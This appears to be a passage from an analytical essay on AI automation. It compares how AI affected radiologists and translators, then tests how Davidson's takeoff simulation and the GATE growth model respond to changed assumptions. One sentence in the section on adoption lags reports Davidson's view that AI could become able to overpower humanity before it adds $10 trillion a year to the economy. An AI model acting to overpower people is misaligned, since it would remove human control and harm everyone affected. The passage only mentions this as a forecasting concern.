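CheXNet beat three of the four radiologists and their average score of 0.387. But the test had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated CheXNet as a fifth reader and scored each reader against the other four. The scores therefore measure agreement, and all of them are low, so human performance was an imprecise standard here. If a reader had a precision and recall of 0.435, the other readers would typically disagree with more than half of that reader's pneumonia labels.

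The radiologists in the test also lacked information they normally use. They had no patient histories and saw only frontal images, although Rajpurkar and colleagues cite research finding that up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

A year later, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) tested a successor called CheXNeXt on 14 findings. Three specialist chest radiologists supplied the reference answers by majority vote, and the study compared the AI with nine other radiologists, three of them still in training. The score was the AUC, which is the chance that a reader ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.

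| Finding | Radiologists | CheXNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.808 | 0.862 |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 |

CheXNeXt did better than the radiologists on collapsed lung tissue and worse on enlarged heart, hernia and emphysema. The differences weren't statistically significant on the other ten findings, including pneumonia, where an advantage over radiologists had made CheXNet famous. CheXNeXt read the 420 images in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took an average of four hours.

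CheXNeXt took very little compute to train. Rajpurkar and colleagues report two stages of about 20 hours each on a single consumer graphics card. At the card's peak speed of roughly five trillion operations a second, that is less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess curve, no cognitive tasks are automated until training runs reach 10³⁰ effective FLOP, a trillion times as much. The comparison is loose, because Davidson's figures describe AI that could take over whole tasks in the economy, and CheXNeXt could only recognise 14 findings. But if radiology has a high compute threshold, it must be mostly because other parts of the work need more compute.

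### Accuracy in other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia:

| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from elsewhere |
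|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The largest fall, from 0.931 to 0.815, had little to do with how well the AI read X-rays. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of NIH's, and a similar network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher chance of pneumonia would have been enough to score 0.861 on the combined test. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined model on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, neither higher than its 0.815 at Indiana.

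A hospital that bought the system because of the 0.931 score would still have got worse results than it expected. The models trained at a single hospital also did significantly worse at the other large hospital, so some of the loss of accuracy was real.

Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, writes that a radiology model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. The typical loss seems to be smaller. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed studies published between 2015 and 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6 percent on outside data, with results ranging from a 4 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. A second review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, found that four in five algorithms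 did worse on outside data and about a quarter lost more than 10 percent. Kelly and colleagues suspect that researchers publish successes more readily than failures, in which case the true losses are larger.

A hospital can't know in advance whether it will get the small loss or the large one, so it has to test the AI on its own patients. Mousa reports that 38 percent of the models whose number of test sites was disclosed in 2024 had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages because both look bright on the scan.

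### How much of the job is reading images

The usual estimate is that radiologists spend 36 percent of their time reading images. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) describes the Canadian study that produced this figure. An observer followed 14 radiologists at three Vancouver-area hospitals for about 154 hours in the autumn of 2012.

| Activity | Share of the working day |
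|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 36.4 percent |
| Supervising scans, procedures, teaching, meetings, consulting doctors, patient care | 43.8 percent |
| Deciding how to carry out requested scans | 12.7 percent |
| Personal time | 7.1 percent |

If AI did all the interpretation and nobody checked it, each scan would take about 64 percent as much of a radiologist's time, assuming radiologists' other work stayed in proportion to the number of scans. The same staff could then handle 57 percent more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If scans increased by that much in this scenario, hospitals would need about 20 percent fewer radiologists than before.

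The 36 percent figure is old and comes from a small sample, so it can't describe the whole profession. The study covered only day shifts at hospitals, and some radiologists do little except read. Jeff Chang, a cofounder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift. If reading takes 90 percent of someone's time, AI that did all of it would let one person handle ten times as many scans. The study also left out radiologists who mainly perform procedures, and including them would have lowered the reading share.

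AI products cover only some of the scans radiologists read. According to Mousa, most look for one condition in one type of scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but a minority of US imaging. A radiologist who wanted AI to check everything would have to choose among dozens of models and combine their results. Mousa expects models that handle many tasks to cover more.

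### Who may sign the report

Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, but nearly all of them assist a physician who still reads the scan. Developers of an assistive tool have to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. Developers of an autonomous tool also have to show that it will reject images it can't handle, such as blurry ones. A retrained model needs new approval, so the AI in hospitals tends to be older than the best available.

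IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is one of the few AI systems cleared to work autonomously. It may examine only adults who have not already been diagnosed with the disease. It needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and must refer the patient to an eye specialist if the photographs are of poor quality. Its maker agrees to pay for damages from wrong results when clinics follow these conditions. Regulators have thus let AI work alone, but on a much narrower task than reading any scan that arrives.

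Most hospitals have no such guarantee. Mousa writes that malpractice insurance often covers only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that a single software fault could harm many patients at once. Gans points out that this risk is real and not just a regulatory obstacle, so it could remain even if the rules changed.

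Payment rules have a similar effect. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. If a hospital let AI read these scans alone, it would save a radiologist's time but lose the payment. The programmes could change the rule if AI improves, but until they do, hospitals have the same incentive to have a physician do the final read, however accurate the AI becomes.

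### More scans and a shortage of radiologists

When radiologists can read scans faster, doctors may order more of them. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. The typical wait for a report on an emergency department X-ray had been more than three days, and it fell by about half in digitised departments. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch, according to Mousa.

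If reading takes 36 percent of a radiologist's time, that increase would be just large enough to offset the time saved by having AI do all the reading. But digitisation can't explain all of the increase, because scanners also improved over the same years. More recently, demand has grown because Americans are older and more of them have health insurance. The growth in scans is therefore weak evidence that AI increases demand for scans, although the growth clearly gave radiologists more to do.

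US radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before, according to a survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Mousa gives a figure of $520,000, up 48 percent from 2015. The two figures are consistent if Mousa's is for 2024. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so real pay rose by about 10 percent.

Radiology had 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, a fifth of them more than 60 days old. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024. The number of active radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years.

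High pay and vacancies show that demand for radiologists has outgrown supply, partly because supply responds slowly. A radiologist's specialist training often lasts five or six years. If more students had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be worse and pay probably higher, even though AI would be just as capable. A shortage also gives hospitals a stronger reason to use AI.

### Replacing the second reader

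Breast screening offers better evidence that AI can take over reading. In Europe, two radiologists review each mammogram, and a Swedish study used AI in place of the second. Fortune (2024) reports that radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. The largest possible reduction is 50 percent if a radiologist still reads every mammogram once, so AI replaced about 88 percent of the second readings.

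This is close to what the threshold assumption predicts if the task is the second reading of a mammogram. Automating that reading matters most in countries such as Sweden, which had only about 70 breast radiologists for 10 million people. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to automate.

The first human reading is harder to remove. If AI could clear the least suspicious half of the mammograms on its own, and each of those had needed one human reading, the 112 readings would fall to 62. The same AI could be used, but nobody would check those mammograms for cancers it missed. The study's lead author, Kristina Lång, told Fortune that a radiologist must make the final diagnosis in every case, because a cancer missed by an algorithm would damage patients' trust.

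Fortune also expects radiologists to keep checking all of the AI's findings for fear of liability, which would remove many of the benefits. The Swedish result shows that a screening programme can avoid some of this checking by deciding which readings to drop, instead of leaving each radiologist to decide how much to trust the AI.

Wide use of a system is poor evidence that it can do the task. An earlier kind of breast-screening software spread quickly in the US but brought little benefit. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and from 2001 to 2018 Medicare paid doctors extra for using it. By 2010, about 74 percent of US mammograms went through such software. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it performed 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer.

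The software could even make people worse at reading films. In a 2004 test that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without them found 68 percent. The gap was largest when the computer had missed the cancer, perhaps because doctors were reassured when they saw no mark. Modern AI is far more accurate, but this problem can persist. Knowable Magazine describes radiologists learning not to rely on AI too much or dismiss it when it is right. Curtis Langlotz, who helped develop CheXNet, told the magazine that it helps to understand how these systems work.

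### What machine translation did to translators' jobs

Machine translation improved in several stages. Frey's *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* traces it from a demonstration on an IBM computer in 1954 to Google Translate, which in 2006 began learning from large collections of texts in two languages. Google released it as a mobile app in 2010. Neural networks improved translations from 2016, and chatbots that could translate followed in 2022. People began using machine translation while it was still poor, so its effects on jobs have no single starting date.

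Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the US, and summarised the results in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025). They found that employment of translators grew more slowly after 2010 where local interest in Google Translate was higher. They also found that demand for foreign language skills fell in other jobs, for all five languages they examined in detail.

A simple comparison between areas could mislead. For example, an area with more immigrants might have both more interest in Google Translate and more work for translators, which would hide any harm from the app. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but shouldn't affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both supported the main result.

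Frey estimates that the US added about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than it would have without Google Translate. Employers never created these jobs, so a count of layoffs would have missed them. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because to get from local differences to a national figure, researchers have to assume that areas with little interest in Google Translate show what would have happened without it. Clients can also hire translators in other cities, which blurs the comparison between areas.

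wxrks, a company that sells translation technology, objects that people search for Google Translate to read web pages, while most paid translation comes from companies with long-term contracts. Searches are certainly a rough measure of what companies do. But if they had nothing to do with it, areas with more searches shouldn't have had weaker growth in translators' jobs. The objection is more damaging to the figure of 28,000 than to the finding that machine translation reduced employment.

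*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of a large freelancing platform, used a different method and found an effect in the same direction. When Google introduced neural translation, translation jobs on the platform dropped considerably for the languages it covered. The drop was larger for standardised texts than for creative ones, as one would expect if AI takes over the easier work first.

The OECD's *Not lost in translation* examined online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. It suggests that machine translation could both help translators and replace them, and warns that its output has "persisting low levels of accuracy and quality". The vacancies predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the current risk to translators' jobs.

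According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of US interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, about when their pay began to fall relative to other workers' pay. Their share of US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak, and for the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy.

These figures cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. A fall of that size is hard to explain without AI, though some clients may have moved their projects elsewhere.

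### Correcting the machine's work for less pay

Many translation agencies now have a machine translate a text, then pay a freelancer to correct the result, which the industry calls post-editing. When one large agency introduced post-editing, it cut a subtitle translator's rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. The translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn as much per hour. Another translator told the Financial Times that agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half, which would require working about twice as fast.

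Translators may not be able to work that much faster without missing errors. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the newspaper that careful post-editing is "two or three times harder" than translating, because he has to study the original and the machine translation together. Translators paid by the minute or word also lose money when they spend longer checking, so an agency may get less checking than it thinks it has paid for.

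Surveys suggest that post-editing has spread widely but is still a minority of many translators' work. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing, and many reported losing work to AI. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29 percent were considering it and 18 percent were undecided.

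In a UK survey, post-editing made up an average of 23.5 percent of translators' work, and nearly a fifth of respondents said it was more than half. In a 2022 survey in France, 57 percent of respondents refused to do it, usually because they found it dull or badly paid. People who feel threatened by AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. Nearly four fifths of the Quebec respondents also had more than ten years' experience, and beginners' experiences could be quite different.

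Post-editing may not last, either. The Financial Times reports that experienced translators are refusing it and less skilled people are taking their place. More companies are starting to use machine translations without correction. In these cases, the task passes from people to people working with AI, and then to AI alone. But the shift to post-editing came with large pay cuts, which can't be represented in a model where every task is either human or automated.

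### Why the two occupations fared differently

AI took over different parts of the two jobs. In translation, it took over writing the text, which was most of the work, and often left people to correct it. In radiology, it matched people at identifying particular findings, while radiologists kept the rest of the reading and all their other duties. The consequences of errors, the rules on signing off and how demand responded made the outcomes for the two jobs differ more.

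| | Radiology | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| What AI matched | Particular findings on particular kinds of scan | Much of the writing, especially in standardised texts |
| Cost of an error | Often high, such as a missed cancer | Low for many texts, high for contracts and court papers |
| Who may sign off | A licensed physician, under most US insurance rules | Usually anyone, though some courts and agencies require an expert |
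| Effect of extra demand | More scans for radiologists to read | Often more machine translation with no translator involved |

Some translators have protections like those of radiologists. Chemjobber (2023) quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee's profile of a translator whose work sometimes goes to courts or government agencies that require sign-off by a human expert. She also needs to understand the legal systems of the countries involved. Television subtitles don't require such sign-off, and a clumsy line in them rarely does much harm.

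Content moderation is an even clearer case of work where a single error usually does little harm, so a company can accept more mistakes. Mousa reports that machines make 94 percent of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram.

Demand can offset automation, but only under certain conditions. Suppose AI lets each worker handle g times as much work and prices fall in proportion. If a 1 percent fall in price raises demand by about ε percent, employment changes by a factor of:

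g^(ε − 1)

If AI doubles the amount each worker can handle, employment falls by 29 percent when ε is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and rises by 41 percent when it is 1.5. In radiology, demand often depends on the wait for a result rather than the bill, but the reasoning is similar.

The formula assumes that a person handles every item. If half of all texts need no translator, employment falls by 29 percent even when ε is 1.5. Someone who uses Google Translate to read a foreign website adds to the demand for translation but creates no work for translators. By contrast, every extra scan goes to a radiologist as long as insurers require a physician to read it.

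Spending on translation hasn't grown enough to make up for this. Frey reports that the US industry's revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, an increase of about 10 percent. Consumer prices rose about 18 percent over the same period, so revenue fell in real terms. Some of this revenue goes to agencies and software companies.

### What two occupations can show

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. The canary could die from poisonous gas or from something else, but if it lives, the air is safe. Since AI seemed especially well suited to radiology, Gans takes the profession's survival as a reason to worry less about other jobs.

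The comparison works only if other occupations face similar conditions. Radiologists have legal protection, a payment system that requires their signature and rapidly growing demand, while many office workers have none of these. Translation looked just as suitable for AI, but translators have fared much worse. A forecaster who had followed only one of these two occupations would have misjudged the other.

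A defender of the threshold assumption can also argue that AI hasn't reached the threshold for radiology. CheXNet matched radiologists on one finding under restricted conditions, but it couldn't have taken over reading a hospital's scans within a year. On this view, Hinton overestimated what AI could do, and radiology is little evidence of what happens once AI can do the whole task. This argument is reasonable for the years after CheXNet, but weaker for the second reading of mammograms, which AI could largely take over in Sweden while people kept the first reading because of trust and liability.

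We can't tell from two occupations how often either pattern will occur, especially since people discuss radiologists and translators because their histories are striking. Most of the employment data come from the US, and much of the evidence concerns AI built for a single purpose. More general AI could take on more of a radiologist's other tasks, and it has already improved translation tools without requiring a separate system for each kind of text.

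Translation still exists as an occupation, and some translators have moved into specialised work that AI does less well. But employment has fallen as a share of the workforce, relative pay has dropped, and many of the remaining translators now correct AI translations instead of writing their own. The US statistics combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech, so the decline for people who translate text may be steeper than the total suggests.

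The decline may also continue if fewer new translators enter the profession. Canada's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise student placements, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI, and another 10 were less willing. Students used to learn on simple texts, which clients increasingly have machines translate.

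## What happens to the models when the assumption is relaxed

Rerunning a simulation with one assumption changed shows how much the results depend on that assumption, but not which version is closer to the truth. The dates in any one run also depend on dozens of other guesses, so the differences between runs are more informative than the dates.

### Changing the curve

Davidson's simulation uses one formula to set the compute requirements of all tasks. If the requirement for 20 percent of tasks stays fixed, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks also lowers it for the easiest ones.

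A forecaster might raise the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ effective FLOP because the hardest tasks seem to need much more reinforcement learning. The requirement for automating 6 percent of tasks then falls about tenfold, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. Effective compute starts out growing about 2.5-fold a year in the simulation, so investors recognize AI's potential about two and a half years sooner.

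Investors can wake up sooner even if the forecaster raises both the compute requirement for full automation and the gap between that requirement and the one for 20 percent of tasks. If the requirement for full automation rises from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the gap rises from a factor of 100 to a factor of 100,000, the requirement for 20 percent of tasks roughly triples, but the requirement for 6 percent falls by about two thirds.

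A small change to the code avoids this. The alternative curve makes every requirement below 20 percent a fixed fraction of the requirement for 20 percent. At Davidson's best guess, the two curves give the same requirements. They separate once full automation needs 10³⁹:

| Share of tasks | Alternative formula | Davidson's curve | Alternative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | top | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
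| 50 percent | 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × (top ÷ gap) | 10³⁵ | 5.1 × 10³⁶ |
| 20 percent | top ÷ gap | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10 percent | 0.139 × (top ÷ gap) | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5 percent | 0.0373 × (top ÷ gap) | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 0 percent | 0.01 × (top ÷ gap) | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |

The two curves also give different results if the forecaster changes their mind in the opposite direction and decides that, once AI can do 20 percent of tasks, a clever trick in how it reasons will be enough for the rest. The gap between the compute needed for 20 percent of tasks and for all of them then shrinks to almost nothing. Davidson's formula moves the thresholds for all tasks, including the easiest, to about 10³², so investors have to wait longer for the first signs of AI's value. The alternative curve leaves the thresholds for the easy tasks unchanged.

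| Change from the best guess | Result | Davidson's curve | Alternative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute | Investors wake up | about 2.5 years earlier | no change |
| | Time from 20 to 100 percent | about 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Gap shrinks to almost nothing | Investors wake up | 3 years later | no change |
| | Full automation | just over a year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |

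The alternative also makes hidden assumptions. When the gap is wide, the compute needed to automate half of all tasks is always about 0.5 percent of the compute needed to automate all of them. AI therefore does less of the research for longer, which is probably why going from 20 to 100 percent automation takes 11 years in the first example. A defender of Davidson's formula could also argue that if hard tasks lie close together, easy tasks probably do too. Nobody has the data to choose between the curves, and the choice changes some results by two or three years.

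### A jump that came from the formula

Updating the simulation's inputs shows another effect of the curve's shape. Epoch AI's later estimates imply that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, much faster than in the original simulation. Assuming that AI from late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³². The faster growth alone brings full automation forward by more than five years, the lower requirement alone by about eight, and both together by about 11.

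With both changes, the share of research tasks that AI can do jumps to about 20 percent in a single generation of models, which has about 100 times GPT-4's effective compute (ten times the compute and algorithms ten times as efficient). The jump is an artefact of the curve, which rises from zero to 20 percent over exactly two orders of magnitude when the gap is 10,000. Davidson expected the distance from about 1 to 20 percent to be at least as large as the distance from 20 to 100 percent. If the curve reflected this, the same hundredfold increase would cover at most half the distance from 1 to 20 percent, and the graph would rise more smoothly.

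Someone who saw only the graph could mistake the leap for a forecast of sudden automation. The date of full automation depends less on this part of the curve, because AI that does a few percent of research barely speeds up research.

### Adding a lag before use

The simulation has no delay between AI being able to do a task and people using it. A simple calculation shows what a delay would do. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 5, and that each task waits some years before people use AI for it. The time that use takes to spread from 20 to 100 percent is then:

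5 years + lag for the last tasks − lag for the first tasks

| Lag, first tasks | Lag, last tasks | 20 percent in use | All in use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | year 0 | year 5 | 5 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | year 10 | year 15 | 5 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | year 10 | year 12 | 2 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | year 2 | year 15 | 13 years |

With a constant lag, AI adoption starts later but takes no longer. The speed of adoption depends on whether the lag grows or shrinks. If lags fall from 10 years to 7, an economy that has seen little effect from AI for a decade goes from using it for a fifth of tasks to using it for all of them in two years.

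Davidson argues in general terms that takeoff is faster if weaker AI has longer lags than stronger AI. Lags could fall as AI improves, because stronger AI might need less adaptation to each office's records and software. But they could also rise, because the easiest tasks for AI may be ones that nobody regulates, while the last to be automated may need a doctor's or judge's signature. The adoption data cover too few years to show whether lags are falling or rising.

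Davidson's thresholds already include part of this effect, because they exclude weak systems that people would need more than a year to adapt to. This exclusion narrows the effective FLOP gap.

Lags also make it harder to infer AI's abilities from its economic effects. In the example with a constant lag of 10 years, people start using AI for the first fifth of tasks five years after it became able to do all of them. A government that waited for large economic effects before preparing for more capable AI would be too late. Davidson likewise thinks AI could become able to overpower humanity before it adds $10 trillion a year to the economy.

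The calculation assumes that delays in using AI don't slow its development, but in Davidson's simulation they would, because AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms. With the best-guess inputs, going from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about 12 years if human investment alone drives progress and about 5 if AI helps. A lag in using AI for this research could therefore delay that point by up to about seven years, while a lag at letting agencies would delay it very little.

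### Letting displaced workers move, or not

Workers can also take time to adjust. A clerk whose task is taken over by AI may need years to find and learn another job. *GATE* has only two extreme settings for this. By default, displaced workers move at once to the tasks AI can't do. In the other setting, they never work again. Epoch AI says that neither setting is realistic and that it included them to find out how much the difference matters.

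The table shows the difference, calculated from the model's equations. It gives the increase in output compared with no automation, assuming *GATE*'s default settings, fixed physical capital and an unlimited supply of AI. The middle column shows a case that *GATE* doesn't offer, in which half of the displaced workers find other work.

| Share of tasks automated | Nobody moves | Half move | Everyone moves |
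|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.35 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 30 times | 45 times |

Early in automation, whether workers move to the remaining tasks has little effect on total output, though it matters a great deal to the workers. The effect on output is much larger later, because the few tasks left limit total output and extra workers can get more of them done.

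Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compared the default with a run that prevented workers from moving. In the default, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. In the second run, it grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Growth still passes 30 percent a year around the point of full automation. But the second run also assumed that investors were unsure how far automation could go and that returns to research were lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preventing workers from moving.

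Potlogea and Ho consider the default results "far too aggressive to be plausible". In the first year of the default run, AI spending is 24 percent of the economy's output. The two restrictions on investment lower this to only about 15 percent, still far above actual spending. Either some other part of the model is wrong or investors are missing an enormous opportunity. Potlogea and Ho take the second possibility more seriously than most economists would.

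The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, criticised *GATE* for fixing how strongly human and AI labour complement each other. He asked for more discussion of new tasks, and for runs with taxes and subsidies, because a single planner makes every investment in *GATE*. He also criticised the assumption that a larger model, which takes more compute to train, can do a hard task with less runtime compute, pointing out that developers usually charge the most per word for their largest models.

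Greenblatt, who also reviewed the model, thought that it was too cautious and that its assumptions amount to ignoring the possibility that AI will become much faster or better than people at research. Greenblatt also couldn't tell which of its many details, such as the runtime trade, affected the results. Potlogea and Ho find the default results too aggressive, so critics disagree even about the direction of the error. Correcting one part of the model could make its forecasts worse if an opposite error remained elsewhere.

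*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a case between *GATE*'s two settings, in which displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. Its model can therefore produce temporary unemployment, which neither *GATE* setting allows. In the mildest of the paper's three scenarios for the years to 2030, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and hardly affects unemployment.

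### Adding a data limit

A lack of data could delay a task's automation even after developers have enough compute for it. Suppose that, on the same five-year path, developers can't get enough data on the hardest tenth of tasks until year 12. AI still reaches 90 percent of tasks on schedule, but the time from 20 to 100 percent rises from 5 years to 12, even though the compute thresholds haven't changed.

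This undermines one of Davidson's conclusions. He argues that a takeoff lasting decades is hard to reconcile with moderate compute requirements, because early automation would attract so much investment that training runs would soon be large enough for full automation. With a data limit, developers could have enough compute for full automation but not enough data. If investors then lost patience and spent less, full automation would take even longer. If data turn out to be easy to increase, his model would instead overestimate the wait.

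A permanent limit on automation changes the results more than a delay does. According to its announcement, *GATE* assumes that any task eventually becomes automatable and that AI without a body can replace human labour at every task, which the developers admit is unrealistic. Suppose that 20 percent of tasks can never be automated. With fixed capital and unlimited AI, output rises at most 5-fold if workers don't switch tasks and 14-fold if they do. Once the economy has built more capital to match, the total increases are about 12-fold and 59-fold. These increases happen only once, and growth then falls back to the rate at which the workforce grows, because *GATE* has no other source of progress.

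The prediction of explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30 percent a year, can therefore still hold with a different curve, a lag or workers who can't change jobs. If AI never learns to do a large group of tasks, growth could still be explosive for a time, but it couldn't stay that high. It could get that high because growth in the default run passes 30 percent a year once AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

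### Davidson's correction for frictions

Davidson corrected for the omissions by judgement instead of adding them to the simulation. He expected automation to take about 30 percent longer in general because of delays in using AI for AI research, delays in moving workers, and tedious work that the simulation leaves out, such as gathering data. But he also added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of less than a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly.

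The table compares the time from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in 10,000 runs, each with randomly drawn inputs, with Davidson's own estimates:

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The median hardly changes because the two corrections nearly cancel out. A 30 percent increase would raise it from 2.9 years to 3.8, but the extra weight on a very fast takeoff brings it back to 3. The main effect is a wider range. The 80th percentile rises by almost exactly 30 percent and the 90th by 60 percent.

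A percentage correction makes sense if the simulation is roughly right and friction slows everything in proportion, as when a research team needs a few extra months to test each new system. It suits the data limit much less well, because that limit adds no delay until AI reaches the hard tasks and then adds seven years. Davidson's estimates also describe what AI could readily do, so the 30 percent doesn't include the years an agency might wait before using AI. It also excludes delays that a government or developer might deliberately impose for safety.

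### What depends on the step

Davidson claims that if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. This doesn't depend on the exact curve, but it does depend on everything else staying the same. Suppose the gap widens a thousandfold because offices and laboratories struggle to fit AI into their work. The same difficulty might make AI's work a poorer substitute for the research that people still do, and leave developers unable to make up for weaker training with runtime compute. If the inputs for these change too, full automation can come later. In one such run, automating half of research tasks could speed up research at most 3.5 times, compared with 8 times at the best guess.

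The models' conclusion that the last tasks to be automated matter most depends less on this assumption, because it comes from tasks being complements. In *GATE*, it holds whether or not displaced workers move to other tasks.

How much output rises partway through automation depends heavily on whether each task is automated all at once. If AI does half the work in every task and a person has to do the other half, each worker can complete twice as much of every task, however many copies of the AI there are. With *GATE*'s defaults and fixed capital, output then rises by 57 percent. If AI instead did all the work in half of the tasks, and people moved to the rest, output would roughly triple. When AI does nine tenths of the work, output rises 4.5-fold if every task is shared and 45-fold if AI takes over tasks completely.

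AI would also speed up its own development less until it could do some research tasks without people. In Davidson's simplified formula, research doubles in speed if people and AI share every task equally, while fully automating half of the tasks speeds it up by a factor of 2 to 8.

The difference arises because an economy can partly make up for a shortage of one service with more of another, but more AI drafts of a report can't make up for a lack of checking. A defender of the threshold assumption can split each task into a part for AI and a part for people, but this restores the larger gains only if plentiful AI work can replace scarce human work as easily within a task as *GATE* assumes it can across the economy. For software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that AI and human effort replace each other much less easily than that. If their figure held everywhere, automating half of the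 work would raise output about 1.8-fold instead of threefold.
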